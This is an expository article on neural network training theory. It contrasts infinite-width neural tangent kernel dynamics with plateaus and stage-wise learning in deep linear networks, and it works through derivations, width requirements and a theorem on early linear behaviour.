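# Early training in deep networks and what infinite-width theory leaves out

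## The claim, and the terms needed to follow it

A neural network passes an input, such as an image, through a series of layers to produce an output, such as a score for each possible label. Training adjusts the numbers in those layers, called weights, in small steps until the outputs are close to the right answers on a set of examples. Nobody can solve the equations that describe this process for most networks, so theorists study simplified networks. Two popular simplifications lead to very different descriptions of how training begins.

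One simplification removes every nonlinear operation, leaving a deep linear network, which multiplies the input by one matrix after another. The product of these matrices is also a matrix, so a single matrix could compute the same function, but training the deep network is less simple. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) found "long plateaus followed by rapid transitions to lower error solutions", with dynamics that change as layers are added. The other simplification lets the number of neurons in each layer grow towards infinity. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) showed that in the best-known limit of this kind, the network's output follows a linear differential equation during training, and on squared error it approaches the targets smoothly from the first step.

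A network that can only compute a linear map may stall and then improve suddenly, while an extremely wide network that can fit complicated functions improves steadily. This contrast is the basis for an argument that the infinite-width theory leaves out something important about early training. The argument is hard to assess, largely because the literature uses "linear" and "early" in several senses.

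### Networks and how they train

A layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$, the activation function, to each entry of the result. A common choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry is the output of one neuron. The whole network, leaving out constant offsets, is

$$f(x;\theta) = W_L\,\phi\big(W_{L-1}\,\phi(\cdots \phi(W_1 x))\big),$$

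where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. The layers between input and output are hidden layers, and the numbers they produce are the network's hidden representations, or features. Width, written $w$, is the number of neurons in a hidden layer. Depth, written $L$, is the number of weight matrices, so a network with one hidden layer has $L = 2$. Papers differ on the counting: what Saxe and colleagues call a three-layer network has $L = 2$, because they count layers of neurons, and some other authors count only hidden layers.

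The loss measures how wrong the network is. Squared loss adds up the squared differences between outputs and targets:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \|f(x_i;\theta) - y_i\|^2 .$$

Gradient descent computes the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights $\theta$ a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate scales the size of this step. As the learning rate approaches zero, the weights follow a smooth path called gradient flow, which obeys the differential equation $d\theta/dt = -\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$. Most of the exact results in this area concern gradient flow, since differential equations are easier to solve than long sequences of finite steps.

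Training usually starts from weights drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero. The standard deviation of that distribution is the scale of the initialization. A neuron in a wide network adds up many inputs, so theorists shrink the scale as the width grows to keep the sums from growing too large, and how fast they shrink it matters a great deal.

Two pieces of mathematics come up repeatedly. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

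$$M = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u_\alpha v_\alpha^{\top}, \qquad s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge 0 .$$

Each piece takes the component of the input along $v_\alpha$, multiplies it by $s_\alpha$, and outputs the result along $u_\alpha$. The directions $v_\alpha$ are at right angles to one another, and so are the $u_\alpha$. The matrix that matters for learning is the correlation between inputs and targets, $\sum_i y_i x_i^{\top}$. Its pieces are called the modes of the task, and $s_\alpha$ is the strength of mode $\alpha$. In a table of living things and their properties, a strong mode might separate animals from plants and a weaker one birds from fish. "Learning in stages" means that the network learns some modes much earlier than others.

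A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions. The smallest deep linear network, $f(x) = b\,a\,x$, has one at $a = b = 0$. With one training example, $x = 1$ with target $1$, its loss is $\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$. Gradient flow changes $a$ at the rate $b(1-ab)$ and $b$ at the rate $a(1-ab)$, so neither weight moves if both start at zero, even though the loss there is $0.5$ and the best possible loss is zero. Raising both weights to $0.1$ lowers the loss to about $0.49$, while setting one to $0.1$ and the other to $-0.1$ raises it to about $0.51$. Near the saddle the gradient is small, so training that starts there can sit on a plateau, a stretch in which the loss hardly falls.

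### Three meanings of "linear"

Training is *linear in the weights* if the network stays equal, or nearly equal, to its first-order expansion around the initial weights $\theta_0$:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The right-hand side is a straight-line function of $\theta$, but it can be a very complicated function of $x$.

A network is *linear in its inputs* if it computes a linear map, $f(x) = Mx$ for some matrix $M$, even if $M$ depends nonlinearly on the weights. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) treat linearization in the data and linearization in the parameters as separate ways of simplifying a network. The two cases at issue here differ in which kind of linearity they have. Lee, Xiao and colleagues observed in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*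 (2019) that deep linear networks are linear in their inputs but not in their weights, while sufficiently wide networks are linear in the changes to their weights but usually not in their inputs.

*Linear convergence* is a term from optimization, and a confusing one, because it describes exponential decay: the error shrinks by a constant factor per unit of time, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic plot. The link to linearity in the weights runs through a kernel. A kernel is a function of two inputs that measures how closely a learning method ties them together. For a neural network with a single output, the relevant one is the neural tangent kernel (NTK),

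$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta),$$

which says how much a small training step on $x'$ changes the output on $x$. In a network that is linear in its weights the gradients never change, so the kernel never changes either. With squared loss the errors on the training examples, collected in a vector $e$, then obey $de/dt = -Ke$, where $K$ is the table of kernel values for all pairs of examples. The solution is $e(t) = \exp(-Kt)\,e(0)$.

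A fixed kernel therefore rules out certain loss curves altogether. The loss becomes a sum of decaying exponentials, so it falls fastest at the very start and more slowly ever after. A plateau followed by a drop cannot happen. (It can appear to happen on a plot with a logarithmic time axis, where even a plain exponential starts out flat.)

The two-weight network shows how a deep linear network can have or lack these properties. Its output is $(ab)x$ whatever the weights are, so it is always linear in its inputs. Its error obeys

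$$\frac{de}{dt} = -(a^2+b^2)\,e ,$$

and $a^2 + b^2$ is its tangent kernel. Suppose both weights start at $0.01$. They end at $1$, and over that journey the kernel grows from $0.0002$ to $2$, a factor of ten thousand, so the decay is nowhere near a single exponential. Nor is the network linear in its weights. At the end of training the true output is $1$, while the first-order expansion around the starting point gives about $0.02$. Now suppose instead that $a$ starts at $100$ and $b$ at $0$. To fit the example $b$ only has to reach about $0.01$, and $a$ moves by less than a millionth. The kernel stays at $10{,}000$, the expansion is almost perfect and the error decays exponentially.

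Larger networks show the same division. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) trained linear networks with $L = 4$ at widths of 10, 100 and 1,000. The loss decayed exponentially at widths of 100 and 1,000 when the initial weights were relatively large, but small initial weights led to plateaus at the start of training that lasted longer in wider networks. The table lists the possibilities for squared loss and gradient flow.

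| Network | Linear in its inputs | Linear in its weights | Linear convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single matrix ($L = 1$) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deep linear network, small initial weights | Yes | No | No |
| Deep linear network, fixed NTK | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nonlinear network, fixed NTK | Not in general | Yes | Yes |

The single matrix is a useful baseline because adding more matrices changes the training without changing what the network can represent, provided the hidden layers are wide enough. *The Accuracy Well* (Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky, 2026) compares linear networks of depth 1, 2 and 3 on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. All three networks map 784 pixel values to 10 scores and start from small weights. Accuracy, the share of images classified correctly, rose steadily for the single matrix, but in the deeper networks it rose, fell sharply and recovered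 much later.

### What counts as "early"

In its shortest sense, "early" means a few steps of gradient descent, or just one. Over a short enough time, every smooth model is nearly linear in its weights because the weights have not moved far. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call this a general fact and reserve the name "lazy training" for the less expected case in which the model stays close to its linearization until training stops. But a single step can be large. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculated the effect of one step of fixed size on an infinitely wide deep linear network, using a scaling other than the one that keeps the kernel constant. That step already changes the hidden representations, with larger changes in deeper layers.

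"Early" can also mean the time before the loss visibly falls, which may be most of the training run. Rawal and DeWeese (2026) point out in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* that when such networks start with small weights, the wait near the first saddle can dominate the early trajectory, even when inputs and targets are plainly correlated. The network can still change while the loss is flat. Gusev and colleagues saw accuracy rise when the loss had barely changed, which is possible because accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest score, and the scores can all be tiny.

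In a third sense, early training lasts until the network has learned roughly the best linear function of its inputs. In *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved that a nonlinear network with $L = 2$ can follow a model that is linear in the inputs, with an extra term for the input's length if the second layer also trains. It can do so for a number of steps proportional to $d\log d$ divided by the learning rate, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. For well-behaved data, that is long enough for the linear model to get close to its optimum.

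These periods are hard to compare. When a network is on a plateau, its loss has not yet started to fall, while a network that has learned the best linear predictor may already have removed much of its loss. Two papers can both report that early training is simple, or both report that it is not, and still describe different parts of training.

### The argument

The kernel limit is the infinite-width limit in which the NTK stays fixed throughout training.

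1. In the kernel limit, training is linear in the weights from the start.
2. Depth then changes only the speed of training.
3. Deep linear networks can show plateaus, sudden drops and learning in stages, all of which depend on depth.
4. Trained networks in practice resemble these deep linear networks in relevant ways.

Therefore the kernel limit misses early dynamics that matter.

Premise 1 is that the linear approximation holds from the first step and continues to hold as the loss falls. The premise has to cover more than the first few steps, because any smooth model is nearly linear over those.

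Premise 2 is most exact for deep linear networks, where Jacot and colleagues (2021) find that the only effect of depth in the kernel limit is to change the learning rate. With nonlinear activations, "speed" needs a broader reading because the limiting kernel in Jacot and colleagues (2018) depends on depth. Adding layers can therefore speed up the learning of some components of the target relative to others, and can change predictions on new inputs.

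Premise 3 concerns deep linear networks with small enough initial weights, and how small depends on the width. It includes the word "can" because a deep linear network may instead be in the kernel limit, where it shows none of these phases.

Premise 4 extends the argument from solvable models to the networks people use, and "relevant ways" can be read more or less strongly. A strong reading is that practical networks stall near saddles and learn modes one at a time. A weaker reading requires only that their features, and so their kernels, change substantially early in training. Saxe and colleagues found that a network with tanh activations learned the modes of their task much as the linear network did, though they expected the similarity to depend on the problem. Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks, the standard kind for images, performed worse when trained in the lazy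 regime. In contrast, Lee and colleagues reported that finite networks, including a wide residual network of a practical design, closely matched their linearized versions.

The conclusion is about the kernel limit, not infinite width in general. Other ways of scaling the weights, including the one Bhandarkar and Hanin used, give infinite-width limits in which features keep changing. The four premises do not show that those limits leave anything out.

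## Why infinitely wide networks can train like linear models

Premise 1 rests on two facts about the NTK. For every network, the chain rule gives a formula, in terms of the NTK, for how fast the training errors change. In some networks, including very wide ones with suitably scaled weights, the NTK also hardly changes during training.

### From the gradient to a sum of exponentials

Take a network with one output, and let $e_i = f(x_i;\theta) - y_i$ be its error on training example $i$. Under squared loss, gradient flow moves the weights at the rate

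$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\sum_i e_i\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta).$$

As the weights move, the output at any input $x$ changes at the rate $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)\cdot d\theta/dt$. Substituting the first expression into the second gives

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,e_i .$$

Each training example changes the output at $x$ at a rate proportional to the product of its error and the kernel value between it and $x$. The vector of training errors $e$ therefore follows $de/dt = -K(t)\,e$, where $K(t)$ is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs at time $t$.

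Everything so far is exact. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, derives the same equation in three lines, then explains that it is hard to use because the kernel depends on every weight, changes as the weights change, and is random because the initial weights are.

Linearizing the network removes the second difficulty, because $K(t)$ then stays equal to $K(0)$. This table is symmetric and has perpendicular eigenvectors $q_k$ with $Kq_k = \lambda_k q_k$ and $\lambda_k \ge 0$. Let $c_k = q_k\cdot e$ be the component of the error along $q_k$. The equation for the errors then splits into separate equations $dc_k/dt = -\lambda_k c_k$, each with the solution $c_k(t) = c_k(0)\,e^{-\lambda_k t}$, and the loss is

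$$\mathcal{L}(t) = \tfrac12\sum_k c_k(0)^2\,e^{-2\lambda_k t}.$$

Each eigenvector contributes one exponential to the loss, and all of these exponentials fall fastest at $t = 0$, so the loss cannot plateau and then drop.

For example, suppose there are two training examples, and the kernel is 2 between each example and itself and 1 between the two. The eigenvectors correspond to the sum of the two errors, with $\lambda = 3$, and their difference, with $\lambda = 1$. If the network starts with an error of 1 on the first example and 0 on the second, the loss is $\tfrac14 e^{-6t} + \tfrac14 e^{-2t}$. Training on the first example pushes the second example's error to about $-0.19$ before it returns toward 0, but the total loss falls smoothly throughout.

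Real data have a much wider spread of eigenvalues. Jacot and colleagues (2018) estimated the three largest for 512 handwritten digits from MNIST and found 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The largest belongs to an almost constant function, so a network following this kernel would correct the error in its average output about 42 times faster than any other part of its error.

Because of this spread, some components of the error finish shrinking long before others in fixed-kernel training. But they all start shrinking at the same time, each at its own constant rate and independently of the others.

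The same solution gives the output at inputs outside the training set. If $k(x)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs, and $K$ is invertible, then

$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) - k(x)^{\top}K^{-1}\big(I - e^{-Kt}\big)\,e(0).$$

An infinitely wide network trained for an unlimited time performs kernel regression, a much older method. The user normally picks the kernel by hand, but here the network's architecture determines it.

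The exponentials depend on using squared loss. For cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, Lee and colleagues had to solve the linearized equations numerically.

### Why the kernel freezes

A network with one hidden layer is enough to see why the kernel might stay put. Write it as

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt w}\sum_{j=1}^{w} a_j\,\phi(u_j\cdot x),$$

where the $a_j$ and the entries of the vectors $u_j$ start as independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 1. The factor $1/\sqrt w$ keeps the output from growing with the width. Many practical networks put this factor into the initial weights instead. Lee and colleagues show that their results carry over to that convention if the learning rate shrinks in proportion to $1/w$.

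Differentiating with respect to every weight and adding up the products gives the kernel

$$K(x,x') = \frac1w\sum_{j=1}^{w}\Big[\phi(u_j\cdot x)\,\phi(u_j\cdot x') + a_j^2\,\phi'(u_j\cdot x)\,\phi'(u_j\cdot x')\;x\cdot x'\Big].$$

The kernel is an average of $w$ independent terms with the same distribution. By the law of large numbers, it approaches a fixed value as $w$ grows, so in the limit it no longer depends on the random draw.

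An order-of-magnitude estimate with $w = 10{,}000$ shows why the kernel stays constant during training.

The gradient with respect to any single weight contains the factor $1/\sqrt w$, so over a fixed training time each weight moves by something like 0.01. The output formula multiplies the effect by another $1/\sqrt w$, so each neuron changes the output by about 0.0001. There are ten thousand neurons, and gradient descent moves them all in directions that reduce the error, so their changes add up to about 1. (The initial contributions are much larger, about 0.01 per neuron, but they have random signs and mostly cancel.)

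The curvature of the network contributes far less. Each neuron's second-order term depends on the square of a weight's movement, so it is about $10^{-6}$, and these terms add up to about 0.01. The kernel is an average over neurons that have each changed by about 0.01, so it also changes by about 0.01 at most. In a wider network, the second-order total and the kernel change are both smaller, while the output still changes by about 1.

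The derivation is longer for deeper networks, but Lee and colleagues measured the same pattern in them. They trained ReLU networks with $L = 4$ on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps. The relative change in the first and last weight matrices shrank as $1/\sqrt w$, while the relative change in the matrices between hidden layers shrank as $1/w$. The relative change in the kernel shrank at a rate close to $1/w$, faster than their proof guarantees.

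Jacot and colleagues (2018) saw the kernel "inflate" during training at a width of 500 and stay almost fixed at 10,000. They also noticed that narrower networks seemed to converge faster, and suggested that the inflation might explain this, since a larger kernel acts like a larger learning rate.

Whether the hidden layers learn anything in this limit depends partly on how learning is defined. Halverson objects that, with a frozen kernel, nothing happening inside the network affects how it evolves, so it learns no features. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, think this claim is too strong. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on text and measured how far the last hidden layer moved as a whole. The distance did not shrink with width, measuring 4.9 at a width of 10,000 and 10.6 at 30,000.

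This is compatible with a frozen kernel, because the kernel depends on averages over neurons. If each of $w$ neurons moves by about $1/\sqrt w$, the layer's output vector moves a distance of about 1. But that vector's length is about $\sqrt w$, so the relative change still goes to zero as $w$ grows. The experiment also doesn't cleanly show tiny individual changes adding up, because the largest change in any one neuron rose as well, from 0.10 to 0.14.

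### What the theorems require

Jacot and colleagues (2018) proved that the kernel stays constant under gradient flow for a fixed depth, training set and training time. They assumed that the activation function is smooth and that the hidden layers become infinitely wide one after another. The remaining technical condition holds automatically for squared loss, because the total error never increases.

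Lee and colleagues went further in two respects: they let all the hidden layers grow together, and they covered gradient descent with finite steps. Suppose the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ of the limiting kernel on the training set is above zero and the learning rate $\eta$ satisfies

$$\eta < \frac{2}{\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max}} .$$

Then, with probability close to 1, the outputs of the network and its linearized version differ by an amount of order $1/\sqrt w$, however long training continues.

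The learning rate is limited because one step of gradient descent multiplies the error component $c_k$ by $1-\eta\lambda_k$. If $\eta\lambda_k$ exceeds 2, the component overshoots zero by more than its own size and grows with every step. The threshold of Lee and colleagues is slightly stricter than stability alone requires. It ensures that the component with the smallest eigenvalue disappears most slowly, as it does under gradient flow.

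The constants in "of order $1/\sqrt w$" depend on the depth and the training set, so the theorem is of little use for a network whose depth grows with its width. Lee and colleagues found that the gap grew with the number of training examples and that a larger width could offset this. With cross-entropy, the outputs keep growing late in training, and two models that diverge early can end up far apart. The argument concerns early training under squared loss, where these conditions are fairly mild apart from the width itself.

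### Output scale, with or without width

Chizat and colleagues show that the scale of a network's output causes lazy training, and that width matters through its effect on that scale.

Their reasoning compares two effects of a small gradient step. The step reduces the loss by some fraction, and it changes the network's gradient by some fraction. Training is lazy if the loss can fall a long way before the gradient has changed much. For squared loss this is guaranteed when

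$$\kappa = \|f(\theta_0)-y\|\;\frac{\|\nabla^2 f(\theta_0)\|}{\|\nabla f(\theta_0)\|^2}$$

is much smaller than 1. The first factor is the size of the initial error. The fraction compares the curvature of the network, as a function of its weights, with the square of its slope.

For example, the two-weight network $f(x) = b\,a\,x$ has curvature 1 everywhere, and its squared slope is its kernel, $a^2+b^2$. Of the two starting points tried earlier, $a = b = 0.01$ gives $\kappa \approx 5{,}000$, while $a = 100$ and $b = 0$ gives $\kappa = 0.0001$. Only the second network is lazy, even though both have one hidden neuron.

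Multiplying the output of any smooth model by a constant $m$ multiplies both its slope and its curvature by $m$. The slope is squared in the denominator of $\kappa$, so $\kappa$ falls as $1/m$, provided the initial output is zero or at least stays bounded. Chizat and colleagues proved that if the initial output is zero and the training time is fixed in suitably rescaled units, the weights move by an amount of order $1/m$, and the model's outputs differ from those of its linearization by an amount of the same order. The model need not be a neural network or have more weights than examples, though with too few weights lazy training may reach only a local minimum.

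Larger initial weights have the same effect. In a ReLU or linear network without constant offsets, multiplying all the weights by $r$ multiplies the output by $r^L$. Chizat and colleagues showed the effect of larger weights in a ReLU network with $L = 2$, trained on targets generated by a network of three neurons. When the initial weights were small, the neurons aligned with those three, but when the initial weights were large, they barely moved. Both networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, but in a 100-dimensional version of the task, the error on new data rose with the initial scale until it matched that of the linearized model.

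Width fits into this picture through the factor in front of the sum over neurons. For a network with one hidden layer and output factor $m(w)$, Chizat and colleagues bound the average of $\kappa$ by a multiple of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt w} + \frac{1}{w\,m(w)} .$$

With $m = 1/\sqrt w$, both terms vanish as the width grows, and training becomes lazy. With $m = 1/w$, which gives the mean-field limit, the second term stays at 1, so the bound no longer guarantees lazy training. Premise 1 therefore depends on the scaling as well as on infinite width.

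### Depth as a learning rate

In the kernel limit the effect of depth can only come through the limiting kernel and the distribution of the initial output. Jacot and colleagues (2018) give a rule for computing both, one layer at a time. Let $\Sigma_\ell(x,x')$ be the average product of the signals that $x$ and $x'$ produce in a neuron of layer $\ell$ before the activation function, and let $K_\ell$ be the kernel of the network cut off at that layer. Leaving out constant offsets, the rule starts from $K_1 = \Sigma_1 = x\cdot x'/d$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions, and continues with

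$$K_{\ell+1} = K_\ell\,\dot\Sigma_{\ell+1} + \Sigma_{\ell+1}.$$

The first term comes from training all the layers below the newest one, and the second comes from training the newest layer. In the first term, $\dot\Sigma_{\ell+1}$ is the average product of the activation function's slopes at the two inputs.

In a deep linear network the activation function is the identity. It passes signals on unchanged, so $\Sigma_{\ell+1} = \Sigma_\ell = x\cdot x'/d$ at every layer, and its slope is always 1, so $\dot\Sigma_{\ell+1} = 1$. Each layer then adds the same amount to the kernel, and after $L$ layers

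$$K(x,x') = L\;\frac{x\cdot x'}{d}.$$

This can be restated in terms of the overall matrix $A$ that the network computes, with $f(x) = Ax$. If $e_i$ now stands for the vector of errors on example $i$, the matrix changes at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -\frac{L}{d}\sum_i e_i x_i^{\top}.$$

The sum on the right is the gradient of the loss with respect to $A$. Apart from the constant $1/d$, the kernel acts on this gradient as $L$ times the identity, so training all $L$ layers has the same effect as training a single matrix with a learning rate $L$ times as large. Jacot and colleagues (2021) obtain the same result with an extra power of the width because they write the network as a plain product of matrices. The learning rate can absorb that factor too.

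The initial outputs of shallow and deep networks also follow the same distribution in the infinite-width limit, because $\Sigma_L$ equals $x\cdot x'/d$ for every $L$. Premise 2 is therefore exact for deep linear networks.

A kernel $L$ times as large speeds up training at a fixed learning rate, but it also lowers the highest stable learning rate by a factor of $L$. A deep network and a single matrix therefore need the same number of steps when each is trained at its highest stable learning rate.

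The equation for $A$ also shows how different this regime is from learning in stages. Suppose the inputs satisfy $\sum_i x_i x_i^{\top} = I$, which means that they have equal strength in every direction and no correlations. The best matrix is then $A^{*} = \sum_i y_i x_i^{\top}$, the correlation matrix whose singular directions are the modes of the task, and the solution is

$$A(t) - A^{*} = e^{-Lt/d}\,\big(A(0)-A^{*}\big).$$

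At any given time, the gap has closed by the same fraction in every mode, strong or weak. With correlated inputs, the rates differ between modes, but they depend only on the inputs because the targets do not appear in the kernel.

A linear network's loss cannot fall below that of the best linear fit. With more examples than input dimensions, the kernel has zero eigenvalues, so the condition $\lambda_{\min} > 0$ of Lee and colleagues fails. The loss still decays exponentially to that of the best linear fit.

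### What depth still changes in nonlinear networks

With a nonlinear activation function, $\Sigma$ and $\dot\Sigma$ change from layer to layer in a way that depends on the pair of inputs, so depth alters the kernel's shape as well as its size.

St-Arnaud and colleagues work this out for ReLU networks with inputs of length 1. They divide the kernel by its value for an input paired with itself, which removes the part of the effect that only changes the speed. For two inputs at right angles, their formulas give a normalized kernel of 0 at $L = 1$, about 0.16 at $L = 2$ and about 0.23 at $L = 3$. In the linear network, it is 0 at every depth.

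As depth grows further, the normalized kernel approaches $\tfrac14$ for every pair of distinct inputs, regardless of their similarity. For $N$ training examples, this limit has one eigenvalue of $(N+3)/4$, for the average error, and $N-1$ eigenvalues of $\tfrac34$, for the differences between the examples' errors. With 100 examples, the average error would decay about 34 times faster than these differences, which would all decay at the same rate. The limit harms prediction more than training, because a new input has the same kernel value with every training example, so training changes the output by the same amount at every new input.

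St-Arnaud and colleagues find that the network can still distinguish new inputs if its depth is moderate relative to how close together the training inputs are. They also show that stopping training early keeps the predictions stable when the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero. Their analysis assumes that the width is always much larger than the depth. They cite earlier work in which the kernel stays highly random when depth is large relative to width, so the deterministic theory does not apply in that case.

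Because of these effects, premise 2 needs the broad reading of "speed" for nonlinear networks. But no choice of depth can create a plateau followed by a drop while the kernel stays fixed.

### How wide is wide enough?

The theorems above describe what happens as width goes to infinity. Applying them to a particular network requires an explicit width that is large enough, and the widths given in proofs are enormous.

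Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, gives an unusually precise example, because the proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It covers networks with one hidden layer, a smooth bounded activation function such as tanh, squared loss and gradient flow. The neurons start in pairs that cancel, so the initial output is exactly zero. If $\lambda_0$ is a positive lower bound on the eigenvalues of the limiting kernel and the network is wide enough, then with high probability

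$$\|e(t)\|^2 \le \|y\|^2\,e^{-\lambda_0 t/2}.$$

The proof also rules out a short plateau in the error, which an upper bound like this alone would allow. It shows that every eigenvalue of the kernel stays above $\lambda_0/4$ throughout training, so the squared error shrinks at a relative rate of at least $\lambda_0/2$ at every moment.

The main difficulty in the proof is circularity. The errors decay quickly if the kernel stays near its initial value, it stays near that value if the weights move little, and the weights move little if the errors decay quickly. Zhu resolves this by considering the first moment at which the weights could have moved too far, and showing that it never occurs in a wide enough network.

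The network must be wide enough that its initial kernel is close to the infinite-width value and does not drift too far during training. Zhu calculated both conditions for tanh networks on small artificial datasets, allowing a 1% chance of failure.

| Training examples | Input dimensions | Width for the initial kernel | Width to limit the drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | $1.8$–$2.7\times10^{8}$ | $2.5$–$5.4\times10^{15}$ |
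| 32 | 16 | $3.9$–$9.0\times10^{8}$ | $1.0$–$5.5\times10^{16}$ |

The second condition determines the required width, which is between $10^{15}$ and $10^{16}$ neurons for 16 examples and between $10^{16}$ and $10^{17}$ for 32. This width grows roughly as $N^4/\lambda_0^4$, and $\lambda_0$ is only about 0.05 to 0.09 in these cases (a numerical estimate that Lean does not certify). For 16 examples, $N^4/\lambda_0^4$ is around $10^{10}$, and the constants in the proof multiply it by several hundred thousand.

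These widths are sufficient for one proof, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. The proof has to cover the worst case at each stage, so it assumes, for instance, that every neuron moves as far as its bound allows and that these movements together disturb the kernel in the most harmful way.

Zhu's work shows how much a single stage of the proof can overestimate the required width. Replacing one standard estimate of the kernel's randomness with a sharper one reduced the estimated width for an initial-kernel step, at a fixed tolerance, by a factor of 36 to 121. The final theorem does not yet use the sharper estimate. It requires so many neurons because of the drift, which the sharper estimate would not help with.

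Experiments suggest that the approximation can hold at far smaller widths. Lee and colleagues trained a ReLU network with $L = 6$ and a width of 2,048 on 256 images, and its loss and outputs closely followed those of its linearized version. The proof requires a width about a trillion times larger for 16 examples, but this comparison is rough because the two networks differ in depth, activation function and data.

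## When a network first learns a linear function of its inputs

The theorems in the previous section cover the whole of training, but only for extremely wide networks. Hu and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer at first behaves like a linear model of its inputs. Their theorem covers only the start of training, but it can apply to far narrower networks. If practical networks also behave this way, their early training is simple in a stronger sense than premise 1 requires.

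### The theorem

This section uses the one-hidden-layer network from the previous section, with each $d$-dimensional input divided by $\sqrt d$. The first-layer weights start as standard normal draws and the second-layer weights start at $1$ or $-1$. As in Zhu's proof, the neurons start in pairs whose outputs cancel. The activation function can be ReLU, tanh or any other common choice, and the loss is the squared error averaged over $n$ training examples.

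The inputs have to meet stricter conditions. They are independent draws with mean zero, each produced by applying the same linear transformation to a vector whose entries are independent and rarely far from zero. Their total variance is $d$, and no direction has more than a constant multiple of the average variance. Normally distributed inputs can satisfy these conditions. In high dimension, the conditions make every input about $\sqrt d$ long and almost every pair nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of order $1/\sqrt d$. The targets can be any numbers between $-1$ and $1$.

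Suppose first that only the first layer trains, and choose any $\alpha$ between 0 and $\tfrac14$. If the width $w$ and the number of examples $n$ are both at least of order $d^{1+\alpha}$, then with high probability

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f_t(x_i)-f_t^{\text{lin}}(x_i)\big)^2 \;\lesssim\; d^{-\Omega(\alpha)} \qquad\text{for all } t\le T = c\,\frac{d\log d}{\eta}.$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $c$ is a constant, and $\Omega(\alpha)$ is some positive multiple of $\alpha$. The comparison model $f^{\text{lin}}$ is a linear function of the input plus a constant, trained from zero by gradient descent with the same learning rate. The two models also agree on new inputs from the same distribution, though they may differ where such inputs are rare.

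When both layers train, the formal result needs a larger width, of order $d^{2+\alpha}$, and the comparison model gains a feature that depends on the input's length:

$$\vartheta_0+\vartheta_1\Big(\tfrac{\|x\|}{\sqrt d}-1\Big)+\vartheta_2\Big(\tfrac{\|x\|}{\sqrt d}-1\Big)^2 .$$

The three constants depend on the activation function. For tanh they are all zero, and for ReLU the expression reduces to about $0.4\,\|x\|/\sqrt d$. Since all inputs have nearly the same length, this feature often adds little more than a constant. It matters when the target depends on the input's length. Hu and colleagues trained a ReLU network on such a target, and a linear model without the feature followed the network much less closely than one with it.

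If the inputs vary by a comparable amount in every direction, the error in each linear component shrinks by a fraction of order $\eta/d$ at every step. After $T$ steps, the fraction of the error that remains is a negative power of $d$, so the linear model has almost finished learning.

The required width can be smaller than the number of examples, which is unusual for results that rely on the NTK. Zhu's proof for all of training, for instance, needs far more neurons than examples. However, Hu and colleagues leave the constants in their conditions unspecified, so their theorem gives no guarantee for any particular network.

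### Why the initial kernel is nearly linear

The first-layer kernel of a ReLU network shows where the linear model comes from. For two inputs of length $\sqrt d$ with cosine $\rho$, the infinite-width kernel is $\rho$ times the fraction of neurons that are active on both:

$$K = \rho\left(\frac14+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}\right) = \frac{\rho}{4}+\frac{\rho^2}{2\pi}+\frac{\rho^4}{12\pi}+\cdots$$

The first term is the kernel of a linear model. With $d = 100$, a typical cosine is $0.1$, and the three terms are $0.025$, $0.0016$ and $0.000003$. The second term has a positive average over all pairs of inputs, and a constant feature in the linear model reproduces that average. The remainder is small and varies in sign.

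Even if each entry of the difference between the two kernel matrices is small, the effects of all $n^2$ entries could add up. The proof therefore needs to bound the spectral norm of the difference, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector of training errors. Hu and colleagues proved that this norm is at most of order $n/d^{1+\alpha}$, while the linear kernel's norm is of order $n/d$. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, would have been too crude. In a simulation with $n$ and $w$ fixed, the spectral norm of the difference fell as $d^{-1.26}$, faster than $1/d$, while the Frobenius norm fell only as $d^{-0.72}$.

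The theorem requires many examples because of the diagonal of the matrix. For an input paired with itself, the ReLU kernel is $\tfrac12$ and its linear term is $\tfrac14$. The extra $\tfrac14$ on each diagonal entry helps the network fit examples individually. These extra entries form a matrix whose spectral norm is $\tfrac14$ for any number of examples. The spectral norm of the linear part grows in proportion to $n/d$, so the linear part dominates once $n$ is sufficiently larger than $d$.

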